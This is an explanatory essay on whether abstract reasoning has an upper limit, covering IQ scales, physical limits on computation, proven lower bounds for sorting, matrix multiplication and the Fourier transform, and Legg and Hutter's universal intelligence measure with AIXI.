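# Whether abstract reasoning has an upper limit, and how to measure it in machines

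## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Abstract reasoning is the ability to find a general rule in particular cases and apply it to new ones. Psychologists measure it in people with pattern puzzles, and computer scientists use similar puzzles to test machines. An upper limit would be a level that no reasoner, human or artificial, could exceed. Whether such a limit exists, and how a measurement could reveal it, depends partly on mathematics and physics and partly on how people define the terms.

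Arithmetic is a useful comparison because its limits are fairly clear. Engineers have made calculating machines faster by many factors of ten, and the limit that physics sets on their speed is still distant. The quality of the answers reached its limit long ago. A pocket calculator finds that seven times eight is 56, and a machine a billion times faster can't improve on that answer.

The limit on speed also applies to any reasoning a computer does, because the computer reasons by carrying out the same kind of operations. It is less obvious how the limit on quality applies. A puzzle with one right answer has a best possible answer, just as a multiplication does. But one method of multiplying works for every pair of numbers, whereas someone who has solved one puzzle may have no idea how to start the next.

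### Finding a rule

Here is a small puzzle. A hidden rule turns each row of numbers on the left into the row on the right.

- 4 1 → 1 4
- 2 9 5 → 5 9 2
- 7 3 3 8 → 8 3 3 7

The rule "write the row backwards" fits all three pairs and turns a fourth row, 6 1 2 5, into 5 2 1 6. A solver who reaches this answer has found a rule in three cases and applied it to a fourth, which is a simple example of abstract reasoning.

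Generalisation, the wider term, means performing well on problems that differ from those a system's developers built or trained it for. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet distinguishes several degrees of it. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every possible position is at the bottom. It plays perfectly but does not generalise, because no position can be new to it. An image classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs generalises locally. A robot that could walk into a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee would generalise broadly. The highest degree, which Chollet calls extreme generalisation, is handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met before.

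It also matters whether a problem is new to the developer or only to the machine. Suppose a programmer sees from the three pairs that the rows are reversed, and writes a program that reverses rows. The program will handle a row of fifty numbers that it has never processed, but the programmer did the reasoning. Chollet objects to giving machines ordinary intelligence tests because developers can solve the published problems and write the solutions into code, as Evans did in the 1960s with a program for geometric analogies.

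Stored knowledge can also look like reasoning. A system that had stored all 10,000 four-digit rows with their reversals would score 100% on four-digit rows but fail on five-digit ones. In Chollet's phrase, developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or more training data, without improving the system's ability to generalise.

Psychologists drew a similar line in people long before. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, summarise Raymond Cattell's distinction between fluid intelligence, a flexible ability to deal with new problems, and crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills that a person has built up. An adolescent may match an adult in the first and lag in the second. Speed is different again. Raiford, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *Extended Norms*, a technical report on a widely used children's intelligence test, give scores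 for 108 highly gifted children on scales where the average child gets 100. The group averaged 141 for verbal comprehension, 129 for fluid reasoning and 113 for processing speed, and one child's speed score was only 66. (Psychologists supplied these children as examples of giftedness, so the size of the gaps may not hold for children in general. That the abilities can come apart is plain enough.)

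The separation is harder to maintain in machines, because speed can substitute for reasoning. Legg and Hutter point out that trying a vast number of possible solutions might eventually work without much intelligence. People once considered memory and mental arithmetic hallmarks of intelligence, but both are now trivial for a computer. Legg and Hutter note that even chess largely reduces to brute-force search. A score is therefore hard to interpret without some account of the system's prior knowledge and how much searching it did.

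### Four meanings of "upper bound"

A *maximum* is the highest value that someone or something attains. In ten-pin bowling the maximum score is 300, which many players have reached and no one can exceed. The correct answer to a multiplication is also a maximum in this sense.

An *unreachable limit* is a value that one can approach but never attain. If a basketball player misses her first free throw and makes every one after it, her success rate is 50% after two throws, 90% after ten and 99.9% after a thousand. After *n* throws it is 1 − 1/*n*, which eventually exceeds any figure below 100% but never reaches 100%. If reasoning has this kind of limit, there is no best possible reasoner, because a slightly better one is always possible.

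A *cap set by resources* holds only while the resources stay fixed. If a baker's oven holds twenty loaves and takes an hour to bake them, no amount of skill will produce more than twenty loaves in that hour, but a second oven doubles the cap. Physical limits on computers are also caps of this kind, although the physical laws behind them can't be changed.

*Shrinking returns* means that ability can keep improving indefinitely but each improvement matters less, so it is not strictly a bound. For catching a train, a clock that drifts by a second a year is hardly better than one that drifts by a second a week. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a remark in which Chollet takes a similar view of intelligence. He calls it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and compares raising it to making a ball rounder rather than building a taller tower, because past some point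 the ball is round enough that further work makes little difference.

Towell accepts that returns shrink near an optimum, but objects that the optimum depends on the problems. Human thought may suit problems that break into a handful of parts, as Towell supposes our ancestors' problems did, but be poorly suited to protein folding, where thousands of parts interact at once. The evolutionary story is conjecture, but the objection holds without it. The traveller's excellent clock, for example, is useless for satellite navigation, where an error of a millionth of a second puts a position out by about 300 metres. Anyone who claims that more reasoning ability would hardly matter therefore has to specify which problems they mean.

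### Scales, and an IQ of 10,000

Asking how high an ability can go presupposes a scale, and scales differ in how much arithmetic they support. *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the usual classification, which comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. An ordinal scale gives only order. On the Mohs scale, which rates minerals from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest), a mineral rated 8 is harder than one rated 4, but we can't infer from the ratings that it is twice as hard. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences in number represent equal differences in amount, but the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as length or Kelvin temperature, has a true zero, so it is the only one of the three on which one amount can meaningfully be called twice another.

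The encyclopedia's example is that an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. The ratio is 2 in Celsius but about 1.6 in Fahrenheit, where the temperatures are 140 and 86. Because the ratio changes with the units, it doesn't describe the objects themselves. In kelvins, which start from absolute zero, the temperatures are 333 and 303, so the hotter object is about 10% hotter.

The intelligence quotient, or IQ, began as an actual quotient. Testers divided a child's mental age, as estimated from the test, by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, so that a ten-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Modern tests work differently. The tester finds what share of a reference group of the same age the person equals or beats, reads off from the bell curve how many standard deviations above or below average that share corresponds to (the standard deviation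 is the usual measure of how spread out scores are), multiplies by 15 and adds 100:

IQ = 100 + 15*z*, where *z* is the number of standard deviations from the average.

Pearson's *WISC-V Interpretive Report*, written for the same children's test, describes a child at the 92nd percentile, who did as well as or better than about 92% of children her age. On the bell curve that is an IQ of about 121, and scores above that get rare very quickly.

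| IQ | Standard deviations above average | People at or above this score |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 180 | 5.33 | 1 in 20 million |
| 200 | 6.67 | 1 in 76 billion |
| 10,000 | 660 | 1 in a number with about 94,600 digits |

The figure for 200 comes from the psychologist Russell Warne, chief scientist of a company that sells IQ tests. Warne notes in *What Does an IQ of 200 Mean* that it is about nine times the number of people alive. The reverse calculation gives the top-ranked person among eight billion an IQ of roughly 195. That person would get 195 whether they were slightly more capable than the runner-up or a thousand times more capable, because the score records only their rank. IQ therefore has a maximum, but it depends on the size of the population and not on the nature of reasoning.

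Real tests reach their limits much sooner. Raiford and colleagues report that only 16 of the 2,200 children in the reference sample scored 150 or more on any composite score. The publisher has since extended the scale to 210 for gifted children, and about 43% of the gifted group got a higher overall IQ as a result. The test ceiling, the highest score a test can give, had evidently limited some of their scores. This ceiling may be well below the highest possible ability. But Warne thinks precision drops sharply somewhere above 150 to 160, where there are too few children to compare anyone with.

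A well-known prediction by Masayoshi Son, the chief executive of the investment company SoftBank, fits poorly with both definitions of IQ. IBTimes UK's *SoftBank wants to kick-start 'singularity', create AI with IQ of 10,000* reported that he told a conference in Riyadh that AI would reach an IQ of 10,000 within 30 years. On the modern definition, that score is a rank in a population that could never exist. On the old definition, a ten-year-old with that score would need a mental age of 1,000. *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth to create artificial superintelligence* (Daniel, 2024) reported Son's later ambition for a machine "10,000 times smarter than a human". That claim doesn't depend on the bell curve, but "times smarter" needs a ratio scale with a true zero, which IQ, like Celsius, lacks.

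Specialists disagree about whether IQ is an interval scale or only an ordinal one, and neither kind permits ratios between scores. RIOT IQ's *Understanding IQ Scores* (2025), from Warne's company, treats IQ as an interval scale, on which the step from 80 to 90 equals any other ten-point step, though it grants that all experts regard test scores as either interval or ordinal. Stevens was less sure, and the table reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists "standard scores", the family that includes modern IQ, under interval scales with a question mark.

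Legg and Hutter want an absolute measure for machines, partly because some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and partly because the population of machines keeps changing, which would shift every score based on rank. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that any single scale can work for general intelligence, because they see no non-arbitrary way to weight the very many possible goals and environments. One formula might give a system a score of 3.56, and an equally plausible formula might give a quite different score. If they are right, general intelligence can't be measured even on an ordinal scale, and there may be no such thing as "the most intelligent possible system". Abstract reasoning is narrower than general intelligence, which helps, but anyone who averages results over many kinds of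 puzzle still has to choose the weights.

### Machines, programs, agents and priors

One response is to stop comparing systems with people and base the measure on the mathematics of computation, which requires a few terms.

A *Turing machine* is an idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape, following a finite table of instructions. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other, given a description of it. An ordinary computer is a universal Turing machine except that its memory is finite, so no computer, however fast, can solve a problem that no Turing machine can solve. Legg and Hutter see no evidence that the physical universe is beyond simulation by such a machine. If a Turing machine can simulate the universe, the same limits apply to brains.

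*Program length*, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. In symbols,

K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x },

where *U* is a chosen universal machine, *p* is a program that makes *U* print *x*, and *l(p)* is the length of that program. A string of a trillion zeros has a very short program ("print 0 a trillion times"). The record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. The connection with reasoning is that a program much shorter than its output has to exploit some regularity in it. The table of 10,000 reversed rows is long, and "write the row backwards" is short and works for rows of any length. Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC* (2026), who consider IQ-style measures too centred on humans, build a test of AI models on this idea, scoring how well a model compresses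 and predicts sequences.

An *agent* is a system that acts, and its *environment* is the world or task that responds with observations and rewards. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, the guesses are its actions, the fallen coins are its observation, and the dollar or nothing is its reward. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is always to guess 1, and no agent can average more than 50 cents a round. If each coin instead lands heads with probability *p*, two heads (probability *p*²) are likelier than one (probability 2*p*(1 − *p*)) when *p* exceeds two thirds, and an agent that notices the bias should switch to guessing 2.

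How soon it should switch depends on its *prior*, which is what it assumes before it sees any data, whether built in, evolved or learned earlier. Every agent needs one. Legg and Hutter give the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone continues with 10, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for *k* = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. Both rules fit the data. People choose 10 because they prefer the simpler rule, a preference called Occam's razor, and intelligence test writers mark 10 as correct because they share it.

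The puzzle with the reversed rows has the same gap. "Swap the first and last numbers and leave the rest alone" fits all three pairs as well as "write the row backwards" does, but it turns 6 1 2 5 into 5 1 2 6 instead of 5 2 1 6. It is also not obvious which rule is simpler. Reversal is the shorter program in a programming language with a built-in command for reversing a list, but it may not be in one with a built-in swap.

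An agent with a sensible prior can also lose. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn, giving the player the note after every yes and keeping it after every no. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player is saying yes, but the stranger shoots anyone who says yes to that note, as planned from the start. A less intelligent player who hadn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, because they judge a choice by how likely it was to succeed given what the player knew.

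## The limits on numerical computation

The laws of physics limit how many steps a machine can take in a second and how much it can store. Some tasks also have a mathematical minimum number of steps. Better hardware can complete those steps faster, but it can't reduce their number.

### Heat, speed and storage

In the 1950s John von Neumann, a pioneer of electronic computing, guessed that every logical operation must give off a minimum amount of heat. The guess was wrong, as the MIT professor Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains. Rolf Landauer showed that the minimum applies only to operations that lose information. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses none, because anyone who sees the output can work out the input. Erasing a bit is different, because it leaves a 0 whatever was there before. The old value has to go somewhere, and it ends up in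 the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The minimum is

*k*T ln 2 joules per erased bit,

where T is the temperature in kelvins and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature that comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Landauer's minimum doesn't cap the amount of computing. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation with reversible steps alone, borrowing energy for each step and returning it afterwards. (In practice every computer makes errors and has to erase them, so some heat is unavoidable.)

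Energy seems to limit how fast a computer can run. Flipping a bit requires the physical system that stores it to move into a state that a measurement can always tell apart from the old one. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that this takes at least *h*/4E seconds, where E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level, in joules, and *h* is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. One joule therefore allows at most about 6 × 10³³ flips per second.

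The proof is short, and *Spacetime foam* (2008), a physics paper, sets it out. A quantum state is a mixture of energy levels Eₙ with weights pₙ that add up to 1. The overlap between the starting state and the state at time *t* is

S(*t*) = Σ pₙ exp(−2πi Eₙ*t*/*h*),

and a measurement can always tell the two states apart when S = 0. For every *x* ≥ 0, cos *x* ≥ 1 − (2/π)(*x* + sin *x*). Applying this inequality to each level and adding up gives

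Re S ≥ 1 − 4E*t*/*h* + (2/π) Im S.

When S = 0, its real and imaginary parts are both zero. The inequality becomes 0 ≥ 1 − 4E*t*/*h*, so *t* must be at least *h*/4E.

Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit in the 1960s of E/*h* bits per second, a quarter of the Margolus-Levitin rate. For a kilogram of matter, this is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second. Lloyd notes that critics faulted Bremermann for misreading the energy-time uncertainty principle, so the later Margolus-Levitin theorem is safer to use.

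Storage also has a limit. Under Jacob Bekenstein's bound, a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most 4π²RE/(*hc* ln 2) bits, where *h* is Planck's constant and *c* is the speed of light. For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, that is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Black holes attain the bound, but a one-kilogram black hole would be so small that it could store only 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about five million gigabytes.

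### A one-kilogram computer

Lloyd combined these limits to work out what the best possible one-kilogram, one-litre laptop could do. By E = *mc*², a kilogram is equivalent to 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. If all that energy went into computing, the Margolus-Levitin limit would allow 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the work among more processors wouldn't raise the total, because with a thousand times as many logic gates, each would get a thousandth of the energy and run at a thousandth of the speed.

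To estimate the memory, Lloyd supposed that the whole kilogram had turned into radiation filling the litre at 587 million kelvin. He counted the states available to the radiation and got 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. This is far below Bekenstein's bound, because radiation at that density doesn't pack information nearly as tightly as a black hole does.

Nobody is likely to build such a machine. Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in 10¹⁰ went wrong, the laptop would also need 4 × 10²⁶ watts to remove the errors, roughly the power output of the Sun. Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is a more useful target. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, and if each stored one bit and flipped it 10¹⁵ times a second, the total would be 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

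Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, showed that energy alone does not cap the speed of computation. The Margolus-Levitin theorem limits how fast a system can pass through fully distinguishable states, but a computer does not need a new one for each logical step. Jordan designed a quantum computer that passes through only about three distinguishable states, however long the calculation is. Its progress is spread over a broad wave, so at any moment it is partway through many steps. The timing of each step is very uncertain, but the timings are correlated, so the steps still happen in the right order.

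Jordan argues that to rule out unlimited speed, one also has to assume a limit on how densely matter can hold information or how fast signals travel. Physicists have good reasons to believe in both limits. But the need for this extra assumption means that 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ is a limit on one kind of operation, not on everything one might reasonably call a step. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) adds that quantum computers reach the Margolus-Levitin rate only if one counts just the energy that drives the logic gates and leaves out the energy contained in the machine's mass.

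### How far off the physical limits are

Analysts often measure AI computing power in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. The figures in *Compute & Hardware*, a reference page on AI chips, imply that each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the chips it makes for Google in its third quarter of 2026, and together they had the computing power of 2 million H100s, or about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip. Lloyd's laptop would be about 2 × 10³⁵ times faster than one of these chips, and his kilogram of ordinary matter about 4 × 10²⁴ times faster. These ratios compare bit flips with arithmetic operations, each of which involves hundreds or thousands of bit flips on a chip, but correcting for this lowers either ratio by a factor of only about 1,000.

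Training GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, took an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations, according to Our World in Data. A single chip of the kind Broadcom shipped would need about 12,000 years to do that many. Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter would need less than a billionth of a second, even if each calculation took a thousand flips.

Today's chips also use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips in January 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, drawing over 10 gigawatts. That is about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per arithmetic operation, or more than 200 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. Each operation on these chips erases many bits, so the real gap is smaller, but still very large.

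Computing capacity is growing quickly, though the rate depends on what one counts. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months, compared with about sixfold growth in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that total installed capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In one recent year, raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, while the capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold.

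If the combined computing power of the world's AI chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would match that of Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop in about 70 years. This calculation is not a forecast. Without gains in efficiency, the chips would use more than the world's present electricity output within seven years, so money and power stations will limit growth long before quantum mechanics does. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) argues in *The Singularity May Be Near* that physical limits on intelligence definitely exist but may be too far away to make any practical difference.

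### The fewest steps a task needs

The mathematical limits can matter at any scale, and sorting is the simplest example. Suppose a teacher wants to rank three essays by quality but can only compare two at a time. There are six possible orders. Each comparison has two possible results, so two comparisons can produce at most four patterns of results, too few to distinguish six orders. In the worst case, the teacher needs a third comparison.

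The same argument works for any number of essays. *n* essays can be ordered in *n*! = *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1 ways, and *k* comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders, so 2ᵏ must be at least *n*!. For 10,000 essays, this means at least 118,459 comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which sorts small batches and then combines them, never needs more than 123,617, so no method can lower that worst case by more than about 4%. A far more intelligent teacher might judge each pair better but would still need at least 118,459 comparisons in the worst case.

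For most tasks the limit is harder to determine, and matrix multiplication is the best-known case. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The school method for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices calculates each of the *n*² entries of the answer from a row of one matrix and a column of the other. Each entry takes *n* multiplications, so the total is *n*³. For 2 × 2 matrices that makes eight multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven and some extra additions. The saving compounds for larger matrices, because the entries can themselves be matrices. A 4 × 4 product takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. *Notes on Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Chan, 2020) explains that, in general, the exponent falls from 3 to below 2.808.

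Researchers spent the next five decades lowering the exponent. It can't be less than 2, because any method has to write out *n*² entries, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. According to Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021), opinions about this were based on "a sense of how the world should be". By 2024 the best known exponent was about 2.371.

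The true exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, or 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how OpenAI settled the matter with two AI-generated proofs. The October 2026 proof gave a method that reaches 9/4, and the November proof established that no method can do better. Several mathematicians soon proved the October result again in their own ways, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) writes the method out as an explicit algorithm. The exponents compare as follows for 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, ignoring constant factors.

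| Exponent | Where it comes from | Steps for *n* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | School method | 10¹² |
| 2.81 | Strassen, 1969 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ |
| 2.371 | Best known method in 2024 | 3 × 10⁹ |
| 2.25 | True limit, proved in 2026 | 10⁹ |
| 2 | What many researchers expected | 10⁸ |

The limit is ten times higher at this size than under the popular guess, and the gap widens as the matrices grow. OpenAI's proof also gives a definite minimum of *n*^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions for each size, not counting additions. For *n* = 10,000 that is 500 million. Maier doesn't expect this to change practical computing, because the exponent describes how the count grows for very large matrices and doesn't measure running times on real machines.

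The November argument works by contradiction. If some method beat 9/4, it could be used to repeatedly shrink a kind of network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. A separate proof shows that such networks can't shrink below a certain size, so no method beats 9/4. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that two outside mathematicians spotted a further result in the separate proof. It shows that a circuit of simple logic gates needs more than a fixed number of gates per item to check a list for repeats, which nobody had proved before for any problem of this kind.

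The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had often heard colleagues express "extreme confidence" that the exponent was 2. He was sceptical because there was no strong argument for 2, though he had none for a higher number either. The value shocked him less than the fact that anyone could prove a minimum above 2 at all. He had never expected such a proof to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

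The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a recording, into its frequencies. The direct method takes about *n*² steps for *n* samples. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, takes about *n* log *n* and runs in every mobile phone and MRI scanner. For sixty years nobody knew whether the logarithm was necessary. In October 2026 OpenAI reduced the number of steps slightly, so the FFT is now second best, though only in what Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, called "some VERY theoretical sense".

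OpenAI's full answer came in November. According to Maier (2026) in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, the transform needs about *n* times the square root of log *n* steps, and circuits exist that come arbitrarily close to this. With 10,000 samples, and again ignoring constants, the direct method takes 100 million steps, the FFT about 133,000, and the best possible circuit about 36,000. Even with a million samples, the FFT takes at most four or five times as many steps as the best circuit. Real programs also spend much of their time moving data, which is not included in these counts, so Maier expects phones and scanners to keep using the FFT.

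### What it takes to prove a limit

Proving a limit on numerical computation requires a defined task, a unit for measuring the resources used, and an argument that covers every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

The minimum number of steps can depend on which operation is counted. If the 10,000 essays already have marks from 0 to 100, the teacher can sort them into 101 piles in 10,000 moves without comparing any two. This doesn't contradict the minimum of 118,459, which counts comparisons. For matrices, *Fast matrix multiplication* (Filmus, 2017) describes the usual convention, in which a program is a list of instructions and each one loads a number or does one arithmetic operation. The Fourier result counts gates, each of which adds two numbers after multiplying each by any constant.

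A proof can also easily cover too few methods. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that the Fourier transform needs about *n* log *n* steps if no constant in the circuit is larger than one. The proof is correct, but it doesn't set a limit for every circuit, because the faster ones use larger constants.

Abstract reasoning most obviously lacks a defined task. A single puzzle can have one. Two different rules fitted the puzzle with the reversed rows, but its author could show which was intended by adding one more example. A game such as checkers can also have one. As Yampolskiy notes, computer scientists have completely solved checkers, so no future player can improve on perfect play. But abstract reasoning has to cover puzzles that nobody has written yet, so there is no agreed list of them, and the problem of how to weight them remains.

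There are too many candidate units for measuring efficiency. One could measure the number of operations a system performs, examples it needs or moves it makes, or the length of the program it finds, and a system that does well on one measure may do badly on another. No one can begin a proof about all methods until both the task and the unit are fixed. Even then, the proof may take a long time. Mathematicians had both for matrix multiplication, but the proof still came 57 years after Strassen's discovery showed that the obvious answer was wrong.

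## Formal measures of intelligence, and whether they have a maximum

Because there is no agreed task for measuring intelligence, Legg and Hutter use all the environments that a computer could simulate. Their measure, *universal intelligence*, adds up the rewards an agent can expect across these environments, giving simpler ones more weight. This fixes both the task and the unit, which makes it possible to prove that the measure has a maximum, though no computer can attain it.

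### The formula

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ.

V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so V is always between 0 and 1. The usual alternative is to discount later rewards by a fixed percentage each round, but this limits how far ahead the agent has reason to plan. At 5%, it has little reason to look more than about 20 rounds ahead. Whatever the percentage, some tasks require looking further ahead than the discount makes worthwhile.

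K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes the environment μ. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit, which formalizes Occam's razor. The weight depends on how complex the environment is, not how hard it is. For example, an elaborate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does is complex but very easy.

Nobody can calculate the full sum, but three made-up environments show how it works. In each one, the agent presses button A or B once a round. The full reward is 1/2 in the first round and halves each round after that.

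- *Constant* makes a full payment whenever the agent presses A.
- *Alternate* always makes a full payment in the first round. After that it pays only if the agent presses a different button from last time.
- *Slide* is a playground slide. At the bottom, A means resting, which earns a sixteenth of a full payment. B means climbing, which earns nothing, but in the next round the agent slides down and gets a full payment whichever button it presses.

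Legg and Hutter describe versions of the last two. The first agent, the stayer, starts with A, repeats any button that has just given a reward, and otherwise switches. The second, the alternator, presses B, A, B, A forever and ignores the results. Suppose the shortest programs for the environments are 2, 3 and 4 bits long, though real ones would be much longer.

| Environment | Program length | Weight | Stayer's reward | Alternator's reward |
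|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Alternate | 3 bits | 1/8 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Slide | 4 bits | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/3 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.337 | 0.229 |

In Alternate, the stayer gets a reward, repeats the button, gets nothing, switches and gets a reward again, so its total is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + …, which is 2/3. On the slide, it gets a small reward for resting and never finds out what climbing would bring, while the alternator does better by luck. The stayer still scores higher overall, mainly because Constant has the most weight.

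Legg and Hutter also argue that Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, has very low universal intelligence. It gets a lot of reward in one fairly complex environment and almost none in the simple ones, so a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would outscore it. They don't know how a human would score. Much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might do as well as a human.

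### AIXI

No agent can score more than 1, because V is at most 1 and the weights add up to at most 1. This bound alone doesn't guarantee a maximum, since the basketball player's success rate is also always below 100% but has no highest value.

Universal intelligence has a maximum. An agent's score is the reward it can expect in an environment drawn at random, with the chances given by the formula's weights, when it doesn't know which environment was drawn. The best strategy under these conditions gets the highest possible score. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that a best strategy exists if rewards are bounded and there are finitely many possible actions and observations.

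Hutter named this strategy *AIXI*. Before each move, AIXI multiplies the weight of every computable environment by how well that environment fits what has happened so far. It uses the results to work out the expected future reward of each possible action, assuming that it will also choose well later, and takes the best one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) remarks that AIXI's top score is unsurprising, since the measure is the quantity that AIXI maximises.

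An agent that uses the same strategy in all three toy environments starts by pressing A. If the reward is 1/32, the environment must be Slide, and the agent climbs and slides from then on. If the reward is 1/2, the environment is Constant or Alternate. The agent presses A again, because Constant is twice as likely, and the second reward shows which one it is. This strategy earns 1 in Constant, 3/4 in Alternate and about 0.198 in Slide, for a weighted total of 0.356. An agent that knew the environment in advance would get 0.396. Even a perfect reasoner without that knowledge would lose the difference, because it has to find out which environment it is in.

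No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Showing that a program is the shortest requires ruling out all the shorter ones, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish. Legg and Hutter add that even if K were available, considering all possible futures would be hopeless in practice.

Computers can still get arbitrarily close to the maximum score, which Leike and Hutter prove using a lookup table. In the toy environments, the first ten rounds carry 1,023/1,024 of the total reward, so an agent that copied the best strategy for ten rounds and then pressed A forever would lose less than 0.001 of it. If the environment has two possible responses in each round, the table needs only 1,023 entries. Such a table exists for AIXI at every length, but no program can produce them all, because that program could then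 be used to run AIXI, which is incomputable.

AIXI's score is therefore an upper limit that no computer can reach. The lookup table also shows that universal intelligence is very different from abstract reasoning. An agent with the table has found no rules, like the system that had stored 10,000 reversed rows, but it gets nearly the maximum score because the formula counts only rewards.

### Three worlds and a change of scale

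*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) considers whether a maximum would rule out an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in intelligence to far beyond the human level. It starts with a world that contains only games of tic-tac-toe. Several strategies never lose, and a program can learn one by playing against itself. After that, a faster computer only lets the program play the same moves sooner.

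Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to follow every line of play to the end of the game. The calculation is far too long for any real computer. Hutter thinks the accessible universe might contain barely enough matter for a perfect chess player, but probably not enough for a perfect Go player, and it's easy to invent a game that would certainly need more. Players of such a game can keep improving without ever playing perfectly.

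The real world is much richer than chess, "possibly unlimitedly" so in Hutter's words, and intelligence there might have no upper limit. But if universal intelligence is the right measure, AIXI's score is the limit in the real world too, and machines can only get closer to it.

Hutter then shows that a simple change of scale can remove the upper limit from a measure of intelligence. In his example, perfect chess has an intelligence *I* of 1, and programs improve steadily from 0 to 1 over some period, so there is no explosion. Measuring the same programs by 1/(1 − *I*) makes their scores grow without bound as *I* approaches 1.

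| *I* | 1/(1 − *I*) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 1 (perfect play) | infinite |

On the new scale, intelligence goes to infinity in a finite time, although the programs and their order are the same. Hutter doesn't regard this as a real explosion. He finds the original scale more plausible, because a program that gains 0.001 is only slightly better, and perfect play isn't infinitely better than poor play.

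Which scale is better depends on the purpose. Suppose *I* is the share of moves that a chess program gets right. Then 1/(1 − *I*) is the average number of moves per mistake. If mistakes are independent, a program that gets 99% of its moves right will make at least one mistake in about a third of 40-move games. At 99.9%, that falls to about 4% of games. The gain is only 0.009 on the first scale, but it could easily decide a match. Hutter similarly allows that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a minute advantage might determine which of them survive.

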